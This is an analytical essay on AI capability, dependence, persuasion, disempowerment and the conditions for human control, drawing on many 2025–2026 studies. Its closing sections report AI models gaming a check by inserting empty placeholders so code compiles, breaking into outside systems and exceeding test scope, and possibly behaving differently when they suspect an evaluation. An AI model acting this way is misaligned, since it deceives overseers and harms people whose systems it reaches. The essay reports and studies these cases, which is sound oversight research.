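Just reading about AI in humanlike terms seems to matter much less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 people read passages about AI with or without such language, and the wording made no substantial difference to their views.

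ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and current models make fewer silly mistakes, but people probably still interpret those mistakes the same way. Committed users may be an exception. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One of them, a business owner whom the paper calls Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly said it was almost finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. Rhonda made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot.

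### Do people underestimate AI?

Low use of AI can reflect what people want as well as what they know about it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans at the end of 2025 about 14 kinds of work. 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, and 44% thought so for service and support, where AI got its lowest rating. Yet nearly half of respondents wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks where they rated it most capable.

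Expectations differ more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared American adults with the company's staff. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

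Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models than the public does, and mathematical results since that study make the staff's first prediction look more plausible. The staff also have a financial interest in AI's success. The different answers to the question about jobs don't show that either group is wrong, because a nurse and a programmer can answer it differently and both be right.

Some disagreements about what AI can do are about the meaning of words. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI. Among the public respondents, 74% strongly believed that AI is incapable of creativity, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Someone who thinks creativity requires intention could believe AI is incapable of it while knowing exactly what AI can produce. The sample was also small and came partly from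 Reddit and university mailing lists.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), by contrast, describes experiments in which participants overestimated AI agents' abilities relative to their own. They also tended to see separate agents as a single intelligence, even when the evidence suggested otherwise.

Publicity probably contributes. In October 2025, six months before the post about voice mode, Karpathy warned that many companies were exaggerating what their agents could do (Fortune, 2025). The two warnings are compatible, because a company can exaggerate what an agent does reliably while most people underrate what it does at its best. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI* cites a study in which Rabanser and colleagues ran 14 leading models 500 times in each test configuration. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but hardly more consistent.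 Someone who knows AI mainly from reports of proofs and discoveries could easily miss how little consistency has improved.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of people to predict how often a particular system will succeed at particular tasks, such as fixing a bug or planning a trip within a budget, and then run the system on those tasks. A large gap between the predictions and the measured success rate would show that people underestimate or overestimate the system. If using chatbots leads people to underestimate AI, those who have used only free ones should guess lowest. Researchers could then give some of that group, chosen at random, a month with the best agent available for purchase, and their guesses should become more accurate. For unreleased models, the companies would also have to publish scores on the same tasks, including the failures.

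Even if people underestimate AI, they aren't complacent about it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. Groves (2026), in an article with the same title about the same poll, reports that the vast majority thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) found the same mood in five surveys with different wording. In one, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

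This weakens the third premise's role in the asymmetry argument, at least for the United States. Hidden capability was supposed to explain why people might not correct course in time. But most Americans already want a correction, so if none comes, ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Access and control

Even people who understand AI well may not control it. In *The Age of the Intelligent Machine*, Amigud (2024) objects to statements such as "we have AI" because they confuse access with control and obscure the power relations between users and owners. Access means being able to use a technology, while control includes deciding what it is for, who may use it and on what terms. Users of ChatGPT's voice mode could ask it whatever they liked, but OpenAI decided which model would answer.

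OpenAI uses a different pair of terms, access and "agency", where agency means people's ability and incentive to put AI to real use. It therefore proposes to address the capability overhang by getting people to use AI more, and more deeply. That may well make people more productive, but by Amigud's distinction it doesn't give them more control over the technology.

Access to AI gives people new abilities. Among employees surveyed by Gallup whose organizations had adopted AI, 65% said it had improved their productivity. The daily users that Beacock and colleagues studied described gains well beyond work. A father in Singapore who had known nothing about support services for autism learned enough with a chatbot's help to judge whether his son's clinicians were any good. In the terms used earlier, these people gained power-to. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, measured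 only how capable people felt, and they note that this feeling may not translate into lasting capacity. The feeling also rarely extended to society at large. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effects.

Open-weight models give people more control than a subscription does. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a model, modify it and keep using it after the developer has moved on to newer ones. Willison was running one of them, Qwen 3.8, on a laptop in November 2026. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months, which limits how long a company can keep a capability to itself. But a laptop can't run the largest models, and hardly anyone who downloads a model could afford to train its successor.

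Amigud thinks technology will always remain a proxy for human interests. If so, easy access mainly hides a gap between AI's users and its owners, as defenders of the instrument view maintain. But the owners' control is also limited, since OpenAI learned of some of its agents' misbehaviour only months later.

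## How capability becomes power over people

Even a very capable AI system has little power without resources or people who rely on it. According to the fourth premise of the asymmetry argument, it gains both when people hand over tasks to it and come to depend on the results.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out how dependence produces power long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, criticized the habit of calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a property of a relationship, and his rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

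$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$

A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A tries. It depends on B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B could get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account what B would give up by switching. Emerson left it to researchers to find out how these two factors combine in a particular case, so the rule predicts whether A's power will rise or fall, but not by how much.

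Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a day and employs 50 trained readers, who read 20 each. It then buys an AI system that reads scans as well as they do. At first the supplier has almost no power over the hospital. If the supplier doubles the price, the hospital can cancel the contract and have its own staff read every scan the next day.

The hospital then stops replacing readers who leave, and some years later it has five. They can read 100 scans a day, so if the AI service stopped, 900 scans a day would go unread. New readers take years to train, and other hospitals couldn't lend any if they had made the same cuts. The hospital would now accept a much higher price, or terms on patient data that it would once have refused. The supplier gained this power only because the hospital lost its alternative. The AI may not have improved, and the hospital needs its scans read no more than before.

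The supplier also depends on its customers. But if the hospital is one of a thousand customers who each pay the same amount, the supplier would lose 0.1% of its revenue if they stopped working together, while the hospital would lose 90% of its capacity to read scans.

Emerson identified four ways in which such a relationship can become more equal, and the hospital could try all of them:

- It could need the service less, by ordering fewer scans.
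- It could find alternatives, such as a second supplier, an open-weight model on its own computers or a larger reserve of trained readers.
- It could make itself more valuable to the supplier, perhaps by serving as a prestigious showcase.
- It could negotiate jointly with other hospitals, so that the supplier couldn't simply sell to somebody else.

Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that meeting the stronger side's demands is less painful. A hospital that decides human readers never mattered much will find the supplier's terms easier to accept but will remain just as dependent.

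In this example, the supplier has the power because it can raise the price, change the model or withdraw the service. The AI only reads scans and makes no demands. So far, the instrument view is right that depending on AI means depending on a company.

But dependence gives power to whoever can withhold the service, and that may not always be the supplier. If AI agents ran the supplier's computers and nobody there could do the job without them, the supplier would depend on the agents much as the hospital depends on the supplier. An agent whose goals conflicted with the supplier's could then, in principle, exploit that dependence. This is still hypothetical. The agents in OpenAI's hospital-data and cryptocurrency incidents got around obstacles, but they didn't bargain with anyone.

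### Loss of skill

The hospital's remaining readers could also get worse at working without AI, which would make the hospital even more dependent. Some evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

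This is a drop of about a fifth among experienced doctors. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because the AI may find more adenomas than the doctors now miss. But it suggests that a hospital can't assume its staff will perform as well as they did before using the AI if it becomes unavailable.

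Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They would call this disempowering only if the person needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on them. Emerson's rule suggests also asking whether someone could take the replacement away. A captain whose receiver also works with Europe's Galileo satellites depends less on the United States than one who can use only GPS. The hospital with five readers and one supplier is in a much weaker position than either captain.

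### When AI gains power, do people lose it?

In Emerson's theory, one side's power over another always corresponds to the other's dependence on it. Bales points out that power-to, the ability to do things, is different because one side can gain it without taking any from the other. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, and the patients can also do more because they are healthy.

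Domination always comes at someone else's expense, but power-to, the ability to achieve one's goals, does not. A simple argument for alarm fails because it overlooks this difference. It says that AI systems will gain power, that power always comes at someone else's expense, and that people will therefore lose it. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money and other resources help with almost any goal, and that is a reason to expect them to seek power-to. Saving the argument would require explaining how an AI system's gain would cause a human loss.

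Bales distinguishes three possible losses:

- *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. On some accounts the ability is enough, even if the systems never use it.
- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build good everyday lives, for instance to get food and shelter or form relationships.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

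People could suffer one of these without the others. An AI system that grew rich and paid people well to work for it might have power over them without making their lives worse. Bales also imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. People would have no say in most of what happened but could still live well.

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a lot of power, and that their goals won't include human flourishing. Even then, the most radical losses require further assumptions, one of which is that some systems have very broad goals. Controlling civilization wouldn't help a trading system that has to give advice on one share within the next minute, but a system that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might seek every resource it can get.

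To disempower people by ruling them, AI systems would need capabilities within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Much stronger systems would have little reason to give people orders. Force would also have to serve the systems better than trade, which is far from certain because people could fight back with the help of other AI systems.

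AI systems could harm people without ruling them, in which case the Goldilocks zone wouldn't matter. A system that took nearly all the land and energy could make ordinary life impossible without telling anyone what to do. But the system would need both a nearly insatiable goal and the ability to seize that much.

Bales thinks the existing arguments for such strong assumptions are speculative and the likelihood of radical disempowerment is unsettled. AI systems have become much more capable since Bales published the working paper in April 2024, but that doesn't show that they have insatiable goals or that force would work better than trade.

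Another condition on Bales's list is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems. Users of coding agents already do this on a small scale when they stop approving each action. The hospital also became dependent voluntarily, and its loss requires no broad goals, force or Goldilocks zone. This example doesn't settle whether many such losses could together disempower a whole society.

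### What a chatbot knows and remembers

Someone who can change what people believe or want may be able to have power over them without withholding anything. Researchers have suggested that AI might be unusually persuasive because it can know a lot about a user, remember their past conversations, argue well and seem authoritative.

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares AI in augmented-reality glasses to a salesperson. Good salespeople talk to customers, find out their reservations and work to overcome them. AI glasses could do the same while seeing and hearing whatever the wearer does, and a company could use them to promote a product or a political cause. This is a forecast, and evidence from text-based AI is mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which tailoring political arguments to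 people's demographics or initial views made little difference, and another in which matching messages to people's psychological profiles made the messages more persuasive.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's rule to memory. Two friends both forget most of what they tell each other, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. A chatbot can keep years of conversations that its user has largely forgotten. Dorri and Zwick describe four ways in which this could give one side power:

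- The AI could bring up past events selectively, for example by reminding a user of an old resolution just before a purchase.
- Its provider could control the account of what happened. A customer who disputes a refused loan may have no copy of the old chats that the provider cites.
- Users could come to rely on the AI's memory and find it hard to switch to a provider that knows nothing about them.
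- The records could gradually reveal a user's fears, temptations and money problems.

Dorri and Zwick expect the advantage to go mainly to the company behind the AI. Their paper is theoretical and has no data of its own. Some of their proposed remedies follow from Emerson's rule. For example, users who could take their records to a competitor would depend less on their current provider.

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the short-term effects of giving a chatbot memory. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a survey, and a control group's had neither. Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it as more competent and useful. Memory made no detectable difference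 to any of these trends.

In an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster in the memory group. If the effect is real, chatbots that remember more about people will also collect more personal details from them. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Their general confidence in their own abilities was about the same with or without personalization.

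These results don't rule out the danger that Dorri and Zwick describe. Five conversations are far fewer than someone might have over several years, and nobody tried to exploit what the chatbot remembered. Every participant used a chatbot, so some of the growing closeness may have come from getting used to the daily routine.

### Persuasion by argument

AI's skill in argument is much better documented. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

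| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned could also practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this narrowed its lead only slightly.

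The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, so an AI may not need to be truthful to be persuasive.

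In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

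An advantage in persuasion could give power to several groups. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it may favour the campaigns and companies that can afford the best systems. Even if everyone has equal access, the suppliers still decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with large ones. In each case people or organizations gain the power, as the instrument view predicts.

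### Persuasion without the user's knowledge

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, but chatbot users can ignore political arguments or leave. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a company could shift users' political views by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. They built a chatbot much like commercial chatbots and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states.

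After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot started arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

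The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect could have been zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable and about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

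The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of its group, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged talk about economics. But lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the result, because the views of the people it reached moved only about a fifth as much as the views of those in the open conversation. A brief remark in a chat about something else is probably less convincing than a sustained argument.

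Users whose chatbot covertly tried to persuade them found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this could lose customers, and outsiders could test the chatbot's answers for a political slant.

The difference between 1 and 21 points probably overstates how much better open persuasion works in the long run, because the researchers measured the effect of open persuasion immediately after the conversation. If that effect faded as quickly as the changes in opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only about 3 of the 21 points would remain after ten months. However, a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive, whereas Velez and colleagues changed only its instructions. But they deliberately chose an issue on which people's views should be easy to change. Even a small effect could still matter in a close election.

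### Disempowerment in real conversations

Chatbots may have more influence when users ask them what to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for harmful cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

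For example, a person might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly convince them that the land is only scrub, pressure them into caring less about the forest than they really do, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. This definition is broader than Bales's in one way, since anyone with a false belief is disempowered to some extent, even if nobody has power over them.

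A conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is fairly easy to achieve on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, and found users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taking actions that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, which would be hard to detect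 because people may never realize their judgement has changed.

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

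In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users they were right to believe they were being watched or persecuted. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users sent and then regretted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Some users treated Claude as an authority, most often an expert or mentor but occasionally a "Master" whose permission they needed. Potential harm became actual harm more often when users gave Claude more authority.

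The study covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses users who regretted something later and never said so. The researchers also found that the automated summaries behind their examples weren't always faithful to the conversations.

Users asked Claude for confirmation or instructions and often accepted its answers. In most of these cases, nobody was using Claude to get the user to do something. Bales shows that one side can gain power without the other losing any. Here the reverse may have happened, with people losing some control over their lives without anyone else gaining it.

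In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users had already adopted distorted beliefs did too, but those in which users had acted against their values did not, probably because many of those users regretted it. The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

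Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots, so training could reward behaviour that disempowers users. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a system that scores possible answers during training. Developers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones.

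## What human control requires

Dependence and persuasion matter to the asymmetry argument because its last premise is that people are losing control. In most discussions of AI, losing control means that people can no longer restrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from what people want to do, and defines control as the ability to set and achieve goals. The last premise already uses this definition.

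Reaching a goal counts as control only if it takes some action and more than luck. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise, which happens anyway, and nobody controls whether they win a fair lottery. Control also requires being able to use the things one has power over, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will stay hungry.

By this definition, people can be in control without directing every AI system, much as a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without controlling each sheep. People can also lose control even when every AI system does what its owner wants. Suppose a bank uses an obedient AI system to answer complaints more cheaply, and customers can no longer get a mistake corrected. The customers have lost some control over their money, even though the system did what the bank wanted and gave it more control over its costs.

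The definition is so broad that many ordinary failures count as a partial loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept this and say such losses have long been possible. Their examples therefore show how AI can weaken control, but not that humanity as a whole is losing it.

### Four conditions

According to Chin and colleagues, control requires four things. People must be able to set and reset goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a wide enough range of possible responses. The people and systems they rely on must also have goals compatible with their own.

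People need to be able to reset a goal when a plan fails or circumstances change. For example, someone who can't find a job might apply for different ones or retire early. AI can interfere with this long before it is superintelligent. Chin and colleagues mention recommender systems that radicalize social media users, who then give up productive goals for unproductive ones. They also mention the chipmaker AMD, which overestimated how well Claude could program. A more capable system might have more influence over bigger decisions. If a government asked an AI for its options in a crisis and the answer left out negotiation, ministers might not consider negotiating.

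People can lose control without an AI gaining it. For example, a user radicalized by a recommender system may abandon their career, but the system doesn't take control of that career.

To achieve a goal reliably, people have to notice what is happening, decide what to do, act and check the result. A doctor treating high blood pressure measures it, chooses a dose and measures it again some weeks later. The treatment can fail if the reading is wrong, the doctor chooses a bad dose or the patient doesn't take the pills. AI can disrupt each of these steps. People whose news is selected by software may have a distorted picture of the world. People's judgement may get worse if they stop using it, as may have happened to the doctors' ability to spot adenomas. An AI agent may carry out a sound decision in a way that nobody intended.

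Speed makes these problems worse. An agent that acts once a second takes 3,600 actions between a person's hourly checks.

Whoever makes the decisions also needs a good model of what they are trying to influence. A doctor, for example, has to know roughly what a drug does. Chin and colleagues take this requirement from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, two pioneers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Meeting it gets harder for AI if the systems improve faster than people's understanding of them.

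An AI system and the organization using it need compatible goals only for the work the system does. A delivery company needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive, but they don't have to care about its market share. Chin and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy and an AI system in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged benefit applicants for fraud. Both systems worked against the organizations that used them, though neither gained control of anything. A more capable system may be harder to keep aligned, because it can find more ways to meet the wording of a goal while missing its purpose.

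Stricter rules don't always help. If the company forbids drivers to leave the planned route, it can supervise them more easily, but parcels will be late whenever a road is closed. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls this a control paradox because people sometimes have to give up control of details to keep control of something more important.

### Too few responses

Ashby gave the condition about variety a mathematical form, the *law of requisite variety*, in 1956. For example, suppose a disturbance moves a dial to one of 1,024 positions, numbered from 0 to 1,023 and each equally likely. An operator wants the dial to end up in as few different positions as possible but has only eight responses, leaving it alone or turning it back by one to seven steps. The best policy is to turn it back to the nearest multiple of 8 at or below its position, which still leaves 128 positions where the dial can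 end up.

No other set of eight responses would do better. If the operator always responded in the same way, each final position could result from only one disturbance. With eight responses, it can result from at most eight. The 1,024 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 1,024 ÷ 8 = 128 outcomes. In bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, the sum is

$\log_2 1024 - \log_2 8 = 10 - 3 = 7$

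If there are 1,024 possible disturbances (ten bits) and the operator has 8 possible responses (three bits), at least 128 outcomes (seven bits) remain possible. If only one outcome is acceptable, the operator can reach it after at most 8 of the 1,024 disturbances, or less than 1%. To reach it every time, the operator would need 1,024 possible responses.

This calculation assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. That is true of the dial, because turning it back three steps from two different positions can't leave it in the same place. It is false of many other things, such as a roof, which keeps out both drizzle and hail. If the dial had a lever that reset it to zero from any position, the operator would need only that one response. For the same reason, fail-safes and limited permissions can work even when nobody can predict what an AI system will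 do.

Switching an AI system off works like the lever only if the goal is to stop the system. The hospital with five trained readers could switch off its AI at any moment, but it would still have 900 unread scans a day. Switching a system off also doesn't undo what it has already sent, deleted or published.

AI can reduce the responses available to people and increase the disturbances they face. Some organizations have cut staff in the mistaken belief that AI could replace them. Chin and colleagues also describe courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals with fake submissions. Time matters as well as skill, because a court that can expose any forgery within a week will still fail if a hundred new ones arrive every day. Judges would then lose some control over trials without any AI gaining it.

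AI can also give people more ways to respond. A journal could use it to screen submissions, for instance, but the editors would then need a way to check whether the screening was good.

### Can people judge what they oversee?

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that all oversight requires overseers who can independently judge what they oversee, and that the further AI capabilities exceed their own, the less they can do so.

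This is a different problem from secrecy. Some US courts use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend only slightly better than untrained volunteers do. Its formula is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if the maker had to disclose it. Disclosure may not be enough for a frontier model. An inspector could have all the model's weights and training records and still not know how it would behave in use, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test.

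Rost rated six ways of governing AI or other dangerous technology, roughly in order of how capable the AI is. The ratings answer six questions:

- *Legitimacy*: could the people bound by decisions reasonably accept the reasons for them?
- *Accountability*: can an independent body see what happens, demand explanations and impose consequences?
- *Corrigibility*: can outsiders correct or stop the AI?
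- *Non-domination*: can the people affected challenge decisions?
- *Subsidiarity*: does authority lie at the lowest level that can use it effectively?
- *Resilience*: would the arrangement survive if one part failed?

| | AI in US criminal sentencing | US regulation of AI medical devices | EU AI Act | International nuclear inspections | UK AI Security Institute | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
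|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
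| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Of the 36 ratings, 4 are strong, 13 adequate, 14 strained and 5 failing. The medical regulator does best, partly because it can recall products. It can also approve a range of future changes to a device in advance, so its staff don't have to review every update. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because, as of early 2026, it couldn't make a company change a model or delay its release.

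People often propose nuclear inspections as a model for AI. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. AI has no equivalent measurements, since tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

The five AI cases, which exclude nuclear inspections, have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 strained or failing ratings, from the least capable AI to the most. The apparent decline in oversight as AI improves depends heavily on the voluntary commitments, which are also the weakest institution. The UK institute and the voluntary commitments deal with much the same models, so the difference between their totals must come from something other than capability, most likely the way the institutions work.

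Rost acknowledges that six cases can't separate the effect of capability from that of institutional design. Rost also designed the questions, did all the rating, and runs an organization that studies this problem. Another analyst could reasonably disagree about some ratings, and Rost marks three as borderline. V-Dem, a project that rates the world's democracies, uses many experts and measures how much they disagree. Rost's ratings had no such check, so they are best treated as one informed person's opinion. Rost offers the patterns only as hypotheses.

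People can keep some control of an AI system even if they can't judge it. As Rost points out, a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. But the regulator still needs a way to know when to give the order.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Overseers can sometimes judge work without reading it all. For example, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated Bun, a popular program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, catches many of the memory errors that had plagued Bun.

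The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at once and merged the new version after 11 days. A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 167 working days to read 535,000 lines. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and it would have taken 195 such reviewers working at once to keep up.

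Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on tests and on reviews by other copies of Claude. Bun's developers had written its roughly 60,000 tests, which contained more than a million individual checks, in a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 did, and the new version eventually passed everything on all six combinations of operating system and processor. At least two further copies of Claude looked for faults in each change. They saw the change without the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume the change was wrong.

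A person still had to watch the process. At one stage, the goal was to get the code to compile, and the copies of Claude met it by replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing copies to reject workarounds that needed a long justification. The placeholders stopped appearing within a few hours.

By July, the developers had found and fixed 19 bugs that the translation had introduced. In one case, Claude had put an instruction inside a kind of check that Rust keeps in test versions of a program but removes from the version people use, so the instruction was removed too. In another, Claude had left a temporary number in the code. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

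Tests can miss faults like these because they cover only the situations someone thought to include. They would be even worse at catching code deliberately designed to misbehave in a rare situation. The reviewing copies may also have missed some of the same faults as the copies that wrote the code.

Few other jobs are as easy to check. Sumner wanted the new program to do what the old one did, so the old program supplied the right answers. There is no similar set of a million ready-made checks for a tax reform or a research strategy.

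In ordinary software projects, AI-written code seems to need more repairs than human-written code. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked code from AI agents and from people in 182 projects after developers had accepted it. Developers changed both at similar rates overall, but they corrected the agents' code at a 46% higher rate. For each additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project accepted without review, its agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the missing reviews caused the extra work.

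### Testing models that may notice

AI companies have the same difficulty overseeing their own models. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, found three incidents. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident only after they started collecting material for METR.

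Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 19,000 working days. Claude found no other incidents as serious, but the reliability of that finding depends on how well Claude judges the behaviour of Claude models.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so the model would probably do this much less often in ordinary use.

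Test results are also harder to interpret if a model suspects that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of cases. If it never suspected a test in real use, it would misbehave there 25 times as often. The institute's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can consider that it may be under test without behaving differently. A model that does behave differently would do just as well in real use if it were just as suspicious there. But all these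 models could get the same good test result.

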